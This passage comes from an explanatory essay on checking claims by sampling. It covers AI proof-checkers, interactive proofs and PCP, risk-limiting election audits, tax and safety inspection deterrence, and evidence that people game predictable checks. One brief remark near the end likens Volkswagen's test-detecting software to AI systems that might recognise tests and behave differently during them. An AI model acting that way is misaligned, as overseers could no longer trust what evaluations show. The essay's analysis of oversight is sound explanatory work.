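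- Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes.

If the eleven had been a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the manuscripts contained a mistake. But all eleven claimed progress on a central problem, and long, ambitious papers may well contain more mistakes than others. Liu also belongs to the group behind OSVerify. The main conclusions of all eleven survived revision, so a very high share of papers could contain a mistake while few contain a false theorem. Anyone drawing a sample should decide beforehand whether to count papers with any mistake or only those with a false theorem.

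An automatic checker could cover all 722, but it misses errors too. Liu reports that OSVerify, running on a deliberately weak model, rejected 58% of invalid attempted solutions to research-level problems when set to reject no more than 5% of valid ones. If 10% of a collection were invalid, thirty random checks at this detection rate would catch at least one invalid proof about 83% of the time, compared with 96% for a perfect reader. In thirty valid proofs, a 5% false alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm 79% of the time, so somebody has to check the alarms. *From Euler to Today* (2025), a study that used a language model to look for errors in human mathematics, judges both Euler and the model to have been wrong in one case.

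Running a checker repeatedly may add less than the formula suggests. Liu and two colleagues had AI systems from two companies review a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, in twelve rounds. None found an error, and then OSVerify found one. If each round had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 times. More probably, the systems shared a weakness that made them miss it.

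Lean certificates make sampling the proof unnecessary, because the computer checks every line. But the theorem in Lean may not be the same as the theorem in the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the two match for OpenAI's results. Translations by hand can also be wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes fifty theorem statements that mathematicians had translated into Lean and reviewed, and a later check by AI systems found mistakes in eleven of the translations. When a manuscript has a certificate, a sampler can therefore skip the proof and check the statement, which is far shorter.

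People and a computer divided the work of checking a separate OpenAI result, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem and left about a million lines of code to the computer. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that the proof establishes. If that is right, the result falls short of what the company claimed even if every line of the code is correct.

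Even if reviewers checked all 722 manuscripts, they would learn little about how often the model is right. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the other attempts ended in a confident but false proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the published results to be correct or repairable, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

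For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues drew 200 recent papers at random from those containing an open conjecture, picked one conjecture from each, and gave it to publicly known OpenAI models. The models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of the 200 conjectures, or about 63%. Because the sample was random, the rate for similar conjectures should be within about seven percentage points of that. It is much less clear how many of the answers are correct. A fresh copy of the same model approved 84% of them, but no experts checked them, and some "counterexamples" were trivial cases, such as a network with a single dot, that the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude.

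### Making one error show everywhere

A false proof can be wrong in a single line out of a thousand, which is the hardest kind of error for a spot-check to catch. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by making the prover write the work in a form where a single error changes almost all of it.

The form uses polynomials, which are formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5. A polynomial's degree is its highest power of *x*. Two different straight lines, which have degree 1, cross at most once. More generally, two different polynomials of degree *d* are equal for at most *d* values of *x*, because their difference can be zero in at most *d* places.

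Take a tiny ledger with two entries, 2 and 3, and draw the line that has the value 2 at *x* = 0 and 3 at *x* = 1. Then do the same for a false ledger with the entries 2 and 4. In arithmetic modulo 7, the lines continue like this:

| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ledger, 2 + *x* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| False ledger, 2 + 2*x* | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

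The ledgers differ in one entry out of two, but the extended versions differ in six places out of seven.

The gain is much greater for a longer ledger. A polynomial of degree at most 999 can pass through any 1,000 entries. Evaluating this polynomial modulo the prime 1,000,003 extends the ledger to 1,000,003 points. If two ledgers differ in one entry, their extended versions agree on at most 999 of those points. A random draw from the original ledger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false entry, while a random draw from the extended version has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the difference. Two offices could compare their copies of a ledger this way by exchanging a single number.

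Usually, though, the verifier has no correct copy to compare with, so she needs a claim whose correct value at a random point she can compute herself. Arora and Barak explain how to turn logical statements into suitable formulas. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal may come to dinner. At least one of Ann and Ben must come, and Ben comes only if Cal does. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be 1 if Ann, Ben and Cal respectively come, and 0 if they don't. The formula

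*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *y* + *yz*)

equals 1 for an allowed guest list and 0 for any other. Adding up its values for all eight lists gives the number of allowed lists, which is 4. A lying prover claims that it is 5.

The sumcheck procedure from the previous section can expose him. It takes one round for each guest and uses arithmetic modulo 101. In each round, the values of his formula at 0 and 1 must add up to the total he is defending. The verifier then draws a random number, and the formula's value at that number is the total he must defend next. She never sees the true formulas, which the table includes only for comparison.

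| Guest | Total to defend | Prover's formula | True formula | Random draw | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3*x* + 1 | 2*x* + 1 | 10 | 31 | 21 |
| Ben | 31 | 9*y*² − 18*y* + 20 | 9*y*² − 28*y* + 20 | 5 | 54 | 4 |
| Cal | 54 | 77*z* + 39 | 27*z* + 39 | 8 | 49 | 53 |

In the first round, for example, 3*x* + 1 gives 1 at 0 and 4 at 1, which add up to 5, so the formula passes. At 10 it gives 31, but the true value is 21. To defend 31, the prover needs another false formula, and then another. After the last round he is committed to the claim that *g*(10, 5, 8) is 49. The verifier puts the three numbers into *g* herself, gets 53, and rejects.

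He would have escaped if, in any round, she had drawn a number at which his formula agreed with the true one. The formulas for Ann, Ben and Cal have degrees 1, 2 and 1, so there are at most one, two and one such numbers in the three rounds. His chance of escaping is therefore at most 4 in 101, or about 4 in a billion with a prime near a billion. In general, for *n* variables, degree *d* and prime *p*, Arora and Barak prove that the verifier rejects a false total with probability at least (1 − *d*/*p*)^*n*.

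The verifier evaluated the formula only once, with Ann's attendance set to 10, Ben's to 5 and Cal's to 8, which doesn't correspond to any real guest list. With only eight lists, counting would be easier. But a hundred possible guests make more than 10^30 lists, and the verifier would still need only a hundred rounds. The prover has to compute the sum over all the lists.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in 1992, applies a similar idea to written proofs. For any claim in NP, the prover can replace the usual short proof with a longer one that the verifier checks by reading only a few symbols at random places. A correctly written proof of a true claim always passes, while anything the prover writes to support a false claim fails at least half the time.

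In symbols, the theorem is NP = PCP[O(log *n*), O(1)]. The O(log *n*) means the number of coin tosses the verifier needs grows only with the logarithm of the claim's length *n*. The O(1) means the number of symbols she reads stays below a fixed limit, however long the proof is. Ten independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 1 in 1,024, whatever the proof's length.

The prover must write down the whole proof before the verifier chooses where to look. She must also test that what he wrote is close to a polynomial, since he could write anything. The main obstacle for human work is that the theorem needs a claim stated so exactly that a computer could check an ordinary proof of it, and "this drug is safe" is not such a claim. Double-entry bookkeeping uses a little of the same idea, because every payment is recorded twice and a single wrong entry upsets the totals. But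 a fraudster can restore the balance with a second wrong entry, whereas with a polynomial he would have to change nearly all the entries.

### Throwing dice for ballots

Election auditors can get a guarantee from a random sample without encoding anything. A risk-limiting audit compares a sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and continues to a full hand count if the sample doesn't support that result strongly enough. If the reported winner lost, the chance that the audit misses the error is at most a small, fixed number called the risk limit. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits*.

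It works because errors too small to change the winner don't matter. Suppose the machines report that one candidate beat another by 2% of the ballots. A misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, which happens when a vote for one candidate is counted for the other. So if the reported winner didn't win, the machines must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. By the formula at the start of this section, 299 random ballots would then have a 95% chance of including a misread one. If all 299 match the machines' records, the auditor can stop, whether 50,000 people voted or five million.

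This works only if the machines keep a separate record for each ballot that auditors can match to the paper. Otherwise, auditors can use BRAVO, a method Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012. Suppose the reported winner got 55% of a two-candidate vote. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot they draw for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the loser. They confirm the result if the score reaches 20.

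If the vote was a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1, as in a fair game. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so the score reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. If the reported winner actually lost, the score is even less likely to reach 20. But if he really got 55% of the vote, the score tends to grow, and reaches 20 after about 600 ballots on average.

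| Reported margin | Least share misread if the result is wrong | Ballots to compare with machine records, if all match | Ballots needed on average with BRAVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 10% | 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 2% | 1% | 299 | 15,000 |

These figures are for a risk limit of 5%. In practice, auditors comparing ballots with machine records plan for slightly larger samples, so that a few harmless misreadings don't force a full count.

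Colorado began using risk-limiting audits statewide in 2017. Counties first submit their ballot records, so nobody can adjust them to suit the sample. Officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a twenty-digit number, and a published program turns this number into a list of ballots to check. Anyone who watched the dice can run the program and get the same list.

Sampling loses its advantage in a very close race. In Georgia's 2020 presidential election, about 12,000 votes out of five million separated the candidates. A BRAVO audit would have needed roughly a million ballots on average, and the state counted all five million by hand.

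The guarantee holds whether the machines miscounted by accident or because someone tampered with them. It covers only the ballots that were in storage when the officials threw the dice. If somebody had already swapped a box of ballots and changed the machine records to match, the sample would agree with the false result, so auditors also check seals and compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote.

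## Why can tax and safety inspections work when most cases are never checked?

An election auditor can stop after 299 ballots because she only needs to know who won. Tax and safety inspectors want every case to be in order, but they check very few. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces but, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), can visit fewer than 1% of them, even with help from state agencies.

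This is close to worthless as a test of whether a particular workplace is safe, since a typical dangerous one would escape detection at least 99 times in 100. But inspections can make workplaces safer if employers who fear a penalty follow the rules before anyone visits. This effect, called deterrence, depends on what people want as well as on what inspectors can find.

### How large must the fine be?

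In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice. An offender compares what he stands to gain with the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it. Suppose a trader can save an amount *g* by hiding some of his income. The tax authority catches him with probability *p*, and he then hands back *g* and pays a fine *F*. On average, hiding the income is worth

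(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*.

If he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about this average, the threat deters him when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*, so the fine must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the gain.

| Chance of catching the cheat | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 2% | 49 times the gain |
| 1% | 99 times the gain |

If the authority audits 2% of returns, a trader who evades £1,000 in tax has to face a fine of more than £49,000, on top of the tax he owes, for cheating to lose him money on average. This assumes that every audit of a cheat finds the hidden income. If half of them miss it, his chance of getting caught is 1%, and the fine has to exceed £99,000.

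Fines cost the state much less than inspectors do, so in theory it could check almost nobody and impose ruinous fines on the few it caught. In practice, a trader can't pay more than he owns, so a fine larger than that doesn't deter him any more. Judges may also refuse to bankrupt someone over £1,000, and inspectors sometimes accuse the wrong person. Real fines for tax evasion are usually much closer to the tax evaded than to 49 times that amount.

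Perhaps people pay because they dislike risk. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo examined this possibility in 1972, in a model that Sandmo later reviewed in *An Evasive Topic*. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to declare, and his satisfaction *U* rises more slowly as he gets richer, so he would turn down a fair bet. Let *M* be the money he has left if he declares everything, *t* the tax rate, *f* the fine per pound hidden, and *E* the amount he hides. He chooses *E* to maximise

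(1 − *p*)*U*(*M* + *tE*) + *pU*(*M* − *fE*).

Hiding the first pound pays for a trader who dislikes risk whenever (1 − *p*)*t* is greater than *pf*, the same condition as for the risk-neutral trader, because the stakes are too small for his dislike of risk to make a difference. It affects only how much more he hides.

A small chance of a fine may not stop a taxpayer from hiding all his income. Take someone with an income of £100,000, a tax rate of 30%, a fine equal to the tax evaded, and a 2% chance of getting caught. Assume he is cautious enough that halving his income would be as bad for him as doubling it would be good. If he declares everything, he keeps £70,000. If he declares nothing, he has a 98% chance of keeping £100,000 and a 2% chance of keeping £40,000. He would rather declare nothing than declare all or even part of his income. Most real taxpayers behave differently, so the model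 must be leaving something out.

### Employers and banks

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, investigated this with an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

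The audits uncovered almost no evasion of tax on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority, but a substantial amount on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark.

A 2% audit rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk an employee runs by understating his salary. The tax authority's computers can compare every employee's return with the employer's figures, so his chance of getting caught is close to 1 and even a small fine is enough to deter him. The 2% matters if he also repairs cars for cash at weekends, because no employer reports that income. The researchers concluded that the standard model can explain the results once it distinguishes between these two kinds of income.

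The letters also fit this explanation. Earlier audits and the threat of a new one both affected how much income people declared when nobody else reported it to the tax authority. Neither affected the income that someone else also reported, where there was very little evasion to correct.

Checking one party's report of a payment against the other's is closer to comparing two copies of a ledger than to a random audit. It works only if the two parties don't agree on a false figure. A builder and a customer can easily do that by settling in cash, while a company with 5,000 employees would need all of them to keep quiet.

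### Scarecrows

Small businesses have more opportunities to hide income than employees do. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with Uruguay's tax authority to find out how such businesses respond to the threat of an audit. They sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million a year in tax. The letters gave truthful information, such as the probability of an audit, which the researchers varied at random between firms. The researchers then measured how much tax the firms paid and surveyed firms about their beliefs.

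Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but not in the way Allingham and Sandmo's model predicts. A firm that weighs costs and benefits should pay more when its letter states a higher audit probability. The researchers think the mention of audits frightened people, who then took little notice of the probability.

If this is right, tax authorities can get more compliance from a few audits than the formula suggests. But the effect would also be harder to rely on, because a letter that works once might do less the fifth time, especially if no auditor ever turns up.

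People also pay for more ordinary reasons. Authorities usually audit returns that look suspicious, so someone who cheats clumsily faces a higher risk than the average taxpayer. Someone who cheats every year with a 2% annual risk of being caught has about a one in three chance of being caught at least once in twenty years. And many people would pay what they owe even if nobody checked. Sandmo's review discusses how to change the model so that some people evade no tax at all, rather than just evading less.

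### What if the cheat doesn't mind the fine?

In the tasting test, a trickster has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds, whatever his motive. If a tax authority's only safeguard is to check a random 2% of returns, each false return has at least a 98% chance of passing. Deterrence can reduce the number of false returns, but it does not make any one of them less likely to pass.

Deterrence fails when people's motives or beliefs differ from those it assumes. An employer who has never heard that a certain dust is harmful won't respond to the fine for exposing workers to it. A firm on the edge of bankruptcy may ignore a fine it could never pay, and someone about to leave the country may ignore any fine at all. It is even less clear what a penalty would mean to an AI system. Soundness in an interactive proof covers all these cases because it limits how often a false claim can pass,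 even when the prover has nothing to lose.

Some proofs do rely on the prover's motives. In *Rational Proofs* (2012), the computer scientists Azar and Micali assumed that the prover wants as much money as possible, instead of allowing that he might do anything. The verifier has a fixed budget and pays him based on their conversation. She chooses the payment rule so that his average payment is highest only if she learns the correct answer.

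Take the dinner party again, where four of the eight possible guest lists were allowed. Instead of going through three rounds of sumcheck, the verifier would ask only once for the share of lists that are allowed. She would then draw one of the eight lists at random and check whether that list is allowed. If the prover's answer is *a*, she pays him 1 − (1 − *a*)² pounds if it is, and 1 − *a*² pounds if it isn't. When the true share is *q*, his average payment is

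1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*a* − *q*)².

His average earnings are highest when *a* = *q*. He earns 75p on average if he gives the true answer, 4/8, and about 73.4p if he claims 5/8.

A payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy in this way is called a proper scoring rule, and such rules were developed to get truthful information from experts. Azar and Micali proved that this approach works for every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are when each one is quick to check. The prover sends only one message, the answer. Researchers don't expect ordinary interactive proofs to work for all of these problems in any fixed number of rounds. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, the two kinds of proof are equally powerful.

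The verifier saves work by relying on the prover's wish to be paid as much as possible. The one list she drew gives her almost no evidence about whether the right number is four or five, and a prover with a £1 bet on five would accept losing 1.6p to mislead her. With a hundred possible guests, overstating the count by one would lower his average payment by only 1/2^200 of a pound, so any other motive would outweigh the incentive to be accurate, including a wish to avoid the trouble of counting.

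### Why should the inspector toss a coin?

So far this section has taken the audit rate as given, but it depends on the verifier's own motives. Inspections cost money, and an inspector may prefer not to do them.

Suppose a firm can save £4,000 by skipping a safety measure. If an inspector visits, the firm loses the saving and pays a £16,000 fine. Each visit costs the inspectorate £1,000. Skipping the measure does £10,000 of harm to the firm's workers unless an inspector comes in time to prevent it. The inspectorate counts this harm as its own loss, and doesn't count fines as income. In thousands of pounds, the outcomes are:

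| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm obeys | Firm 0, inspectorate −1 | Firm 0, inspectorate 0 |
| Firm skips the measure | Firm −16, inspectorate −1 | Firm +4, inspectorate −10 |

If the inspector always visited, the firm would obey, and her visits would waste money. If she never visited, the firm would skip the measure, and she would then do better to visit. Neither can settle on a fixed plan, because the other would take advantage of it.

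The only stable outcome is for both the inspector and the firm to randomise. The inspector visits with probability 20%. The firm then gains nothing on average by skipping the measure, because an 80% chance of gaining £4,000 is offset by a 20% chance of losing £16,000. The firm skips it with probability 10%, so one firm in ten is dangerous on average. A visit is then worth exactly the £1,000 it costs, because it has a 10% chance of preventing a £10,000 loss. The inspectorate therefore loses £1,000 per firm on average whether or not the inspector visits.

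She can do much better with a binding policy of visiting 21% of firms. A firm that skips the measure then loses £200 on average, so every risk-neutral firm obeys. The inspectorate's loss falls from £1,000 per firm to £210, the cost of the visits, and no workers come to harm.

The visits still have to be random. If she published a list of the 210 firms out of 1,000 that she planned to visit, the other 790 could skip the measure without being caught. If she draws lots instead, every firm has the same 21% chance of a visit.

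But she has a reason to break her promise. Once every firm obeys, each visit costs £1,000 and finds nothing. A firm that expects her to notice this will start skipping the measure again, and they end up back at 20% and 10%. A larger fine doesn't improve compliance as long as she can change her mind. If it rises from £16,000 to £36,000, she visits half as often, and firms break the rule just as often as before. With a binding policy, the larger fine lets her halve the number of visits while every firm still obeys.

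Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, studied a tax authority that can commit to an audit policy in advance. They showed that in very general circumstances it should audit some reports at random and reward people whom an audit shows to have told the truth. The reward increases the advantage of honesty over cheating. In the example above, a £4,000 bonus for every firm that an inspector finds obeying the rules would cut the necessary rate of visits from 20% to about 17%. The authority could recover the cost of the bonuses by taxing everyone slightly more.

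Making the promise binding is harder. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that once the reports are in, a costly audit no longer serves the auditor's interests. A random policy is also difficult to enforce, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the auditor followed it. If she promised to visit each of 100 firms with probability 20% and visited only fifteen, she might have been lazy, or the low number might have been chance. Insurers have the same difficulty with claims. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* finds that when an insurer cannot credibly promise to audit, its customers will sometimes lie about the size of their losses.

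One solution is to put a manager in charge of audits. A government may be able to bind itself only on totals, because the public can't see how it divides its audit budget between individual cases. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that such a government can do as well as one that can bind itself on every detail if it pays the manager according to those totals. Colorado's election officials solve the problem more directly by throwing their dice in public, so anyone can see which ballots they are supposed to examine.

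### Does the threat work?

The most reliable evidence on inspections comes from programmes that chose their targets at random. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that other comparisons between inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment. Inspectors often visit a factory because it has just had an unusually bad year. The next year would probably have been better anyway, so a simple comparison overstates the benefit of inspection. In other cases, they visit because a factory is getting worse, which makes their visits look harmful.

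In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) varied the chance of an audit across more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but it told some villages, chosen at random, that an audit was certain. To measure theft, Olken compared what each village claimed to have spent with engineers' independent estimates of the quantities and prices of everything that went into its road.

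The announcement reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, and Olken calculated that the savings exceeded the cost of the audits. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average, because it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. This may be because a worker notices when his own pay is short, while nobody in particular loses when a road contains too little gravel.

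According to the formula, the fine has to exceed 24 times the stolen sum when the chance of getting caught is 4%. At 100%, any fine should be enough. Yet a good deal of money still went missing in villages that knew an auditor was coming. An official who expects an audit may still hope that the auditor will overlook the theft or that nobody will punish him. The experiment also compared a low audit rate with a guaranteed audit, so it doesn't show how much villages would have responded to a rise from 4% to 10%.

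California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injury rates fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fall by 26%. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the researchers had found no effect on employment or wages and no damage to the firms' sales, credit ratings or chances of survival.

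Brazil's federal government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for misuse of federal funds. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020) reports a sample of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Some municipalities were audited more than once, which made it possible to test whether an earlier audit had changed anything. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely.

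Mayors knew their chances in any one lottery but not how many lotteries the government would hold, so Avis and colleagues think that an audit could change a mayor's view of the risk. Using a theoretical model, they estimated that most of the reduction came from fear of consequences other than losing an election. Such consequences did not always follow. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that senior officials in Brazil tended to stay in office immediately after an audit, even when it had uncovered strong evidence of corruption. That may help explain why the overall effect was only 8%.

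The California and Brazil studies show what happens after an inspection, which only partly explains how checking a few cases can protect the rest. Workplaces and municipalities that were not randomly selected also knew that inspectors might come. If this threat improved both groups' behaviour equally, comparing them would not reveal any of that improvement.

Inspections directly prevent only a small share of a country's workplace injuries. Suppose OSHA visited a different 1% of workplaces each year, and each visit reduced serious injuries there by 9% for five years. About 5% of workplaces would be benefiting at any time, so if they were typical, serious injuries nationally would fall by only about 0.45%. Any larger fall would have to come from deterrence or from choosing better targets. The Danish letters and the Indonesian announcements are better evidence of deterrence, because they changed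 behaviour before any auditor arrived.

### Should inspectors go where they expect trouble?

Random inspections can seem a poor use of an inspector's time if she already knows which factories are dangerous. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where an environmental regulator agreed to double its inspections of a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and to make the extra visits at random. The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly, and the researchers suspected that they had gone to the wrong plants.

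When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, they concentrated on a few. Half of the plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used a model of the regulator's behaviour to estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less secure than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so it could have chosen plants even better.

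OSHA could also have targeted its inspections better. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme that had allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over the next five years. The researchers used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting those workplaces.

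The workplaces with the most injuries aren't necessarily the ones where an inspection helps most, since some kinds of work may be dangerous however often inspectors visit. Still, in this case, sending inspectors wherever the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many as the more sophisticated rule. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) urged OSHA to adopt such methods because its budget is unlikely to grow.

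The case for targeting is strong if the aim is to find or fix as many faults as possible with a fixed number of visits. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms and can visit 100. A hundred of the firms look risky, and 30% of these break the rules, compared with 2% of the other 900. Visiting all the risky firms would uncover 30 violations, while 100 random visits would uncover about five.

But the 900 firms may eventually realise that nobody will visit them. If the share that breaks the rules then rises from 2% to 10%, there will be 72 additional violations, far more than the 25 that the agency gained by targeting. To prevent this, the agency could make 80 visits to risky firms and choose the other 20 at random from the rest. It would then find about 24 violations instead of 30, and every firm would face some chance of a visit.

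Twenty random visits among 900 firms give each a 2.2% chance of being visited, so by the formula the fine must exceed 44 times the gain for that risk to deter a firm. If fines are smaller, the visits will deter only firms that overestimate the risk or respond to it as the firms in Uruguay seem to have done.

Firms can also manipulate a targeting rule that they understand. If the agency visits those that report the most injuries, a firm can avoid a visit by reporting fewer. The Center for Progressive Reform published an account of research on OSHA's enforcement data which found that targeting by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that were following the rules. It also missed firms with low injury rates that had reported inaccurately or had exposed workers to dangers that hadn't yet caused serious harm. A firm can't escape a random draw by changing its report. (When people can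 foresee an inspection in other ways, the same problem takes different forms.)

Random visits are also the easiest way to find out how common violations are. In the example, 30% of targeted visits would uncover a violation, but the true rate among all 1,000 firms is 4.8%. An agency that trained a computer model only on targeted visits would learn only about firms it already distrusted. Johnson and colleagues could estimate how much OSHA would gain from better targeting because OSHA had allocated some inspections at random. However, twenty random visits to firms with a 2% violation rate would find no violations about two-thirds of the time, so an agency with such a small sample would have to combine the results of several years.

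Even a large random sample can mislead if inspectors don't recognise the fault. Tax authorities use random audits to estimate how much tax people evade. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) argues that these audits are good at uncovering fairly simple evasion, such as not reporting income from self-employment, but can't measure evasion by the very rich, who are too few in the samples and use methods the audits don't detect. If 40,000 taxpayers were drawn with equal chances, only about four would belong to the richest 0.01%. An authority can correct this by drawing more rich people, but auditors who can't trace money through foreign shell companies will still miss evasion that relies on them.

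An agency can therefore combine targeting with random selection. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) analyse an authority that shares out money among people who all want as much as possible, and that can audit only some of them. The best scheme they find uses random audits aimed at particular claimants. The authority also has to adjust what it pays people, because with so few audits the threat of getting caught isn't enough to keep everyone honest.

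## What happens when people can foresee the check?

Suppose an inspector has time to visit a factory one working day in five. If she decides at random each morning whether to go, the factory faces a 20% chance of a visit every day. If she always comes on Monday, she makes as many visits, but the chance is 100% on Mondays and zero for the rest of the week. A manager who knows this needs to obey the rules only on Mondays to avoid being caught. Researchers have measured how much people exploit such knowledge, in two cases by varying the schedule at random.

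### One day in six

US law limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether each county meets the limits. Most monitors collect particles on a filter that staff must retrieve and take to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that running a site every day cost about $41,000 a year, and running it one day in six cost about half as much. The agency therefore lets hundreds of sites run one day in six, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

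Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them. The satellite estimates how many particles are in the air from how much sunlight they block. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed roughly level for those five days and dipped on the sixth, when it was monitored.

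Hardly anything else in a city follows a six-day cycle. Each monitoring date falls on a different weekday from the last, so quiet Sundays can't explain the gap. Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to create one:

- There was no gap around sites that monitored the air every day.
- There was none around more than 800 sites that measured pollutants without a legal limit, although most of them followed the same calendar.
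- At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while they were running and disappeared afterwards.

When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on its former monitoring days and barely changed on other days. Polluters therefore seem to have cut back on monitored days rather than shifting pollution to other days.

A gap of 1.6% is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But this is an average over periods when a county was at little risk of breaking the law and periods when it was close to doing so. The gap exceeded 7% after a month in which particles had averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the long-run limit at the time, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. If pollution at ground level followed the same pattern, the true average during a bad period would have been about 15.3 when a monitor recorded 14.5.

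The satellite data don't show who was responsible. Zou suspects that local officials played a part, because they see the monthly readings and their county is penalised for exceeding the limit. They also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Officials were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, but across 6,232 warnings that amounts to only about 100 extra, probably too few to explain much of the gap. Volkswagen's engineers similarly used software that cut a car's emissions when it detected a laboratory test, and AI systems that recognise tests might also behave differently during them.

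### Fish under the counter

Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish breed. People buy most of their hake at street markets, from groups of vendors who move between neighbourhoods on a fixed weekly schedule. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak persuaded the national fisheries service to send inspectors to 83 of these groups, chosen at random, but not to another 23. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

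Inspectors visited 39 of the groups on a regular schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and the other 44 on days chosen at random each week. The researchers also randomly assigned each group to get one visit a week or more than one.

Vendors would not have admitted to selling hake illegally, so the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy it. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points, while predictable ones reduced it by 6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If predictability made no difference, a gap this large between the two schedules would arise less than 4% of the time.

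Vendors inspected on a regular schedule seem to have learned which of their markets the inspectors skipped, and to have sold hake there. The evidence for this is weaker, because the inspectors chose which of a group's markets to visit.

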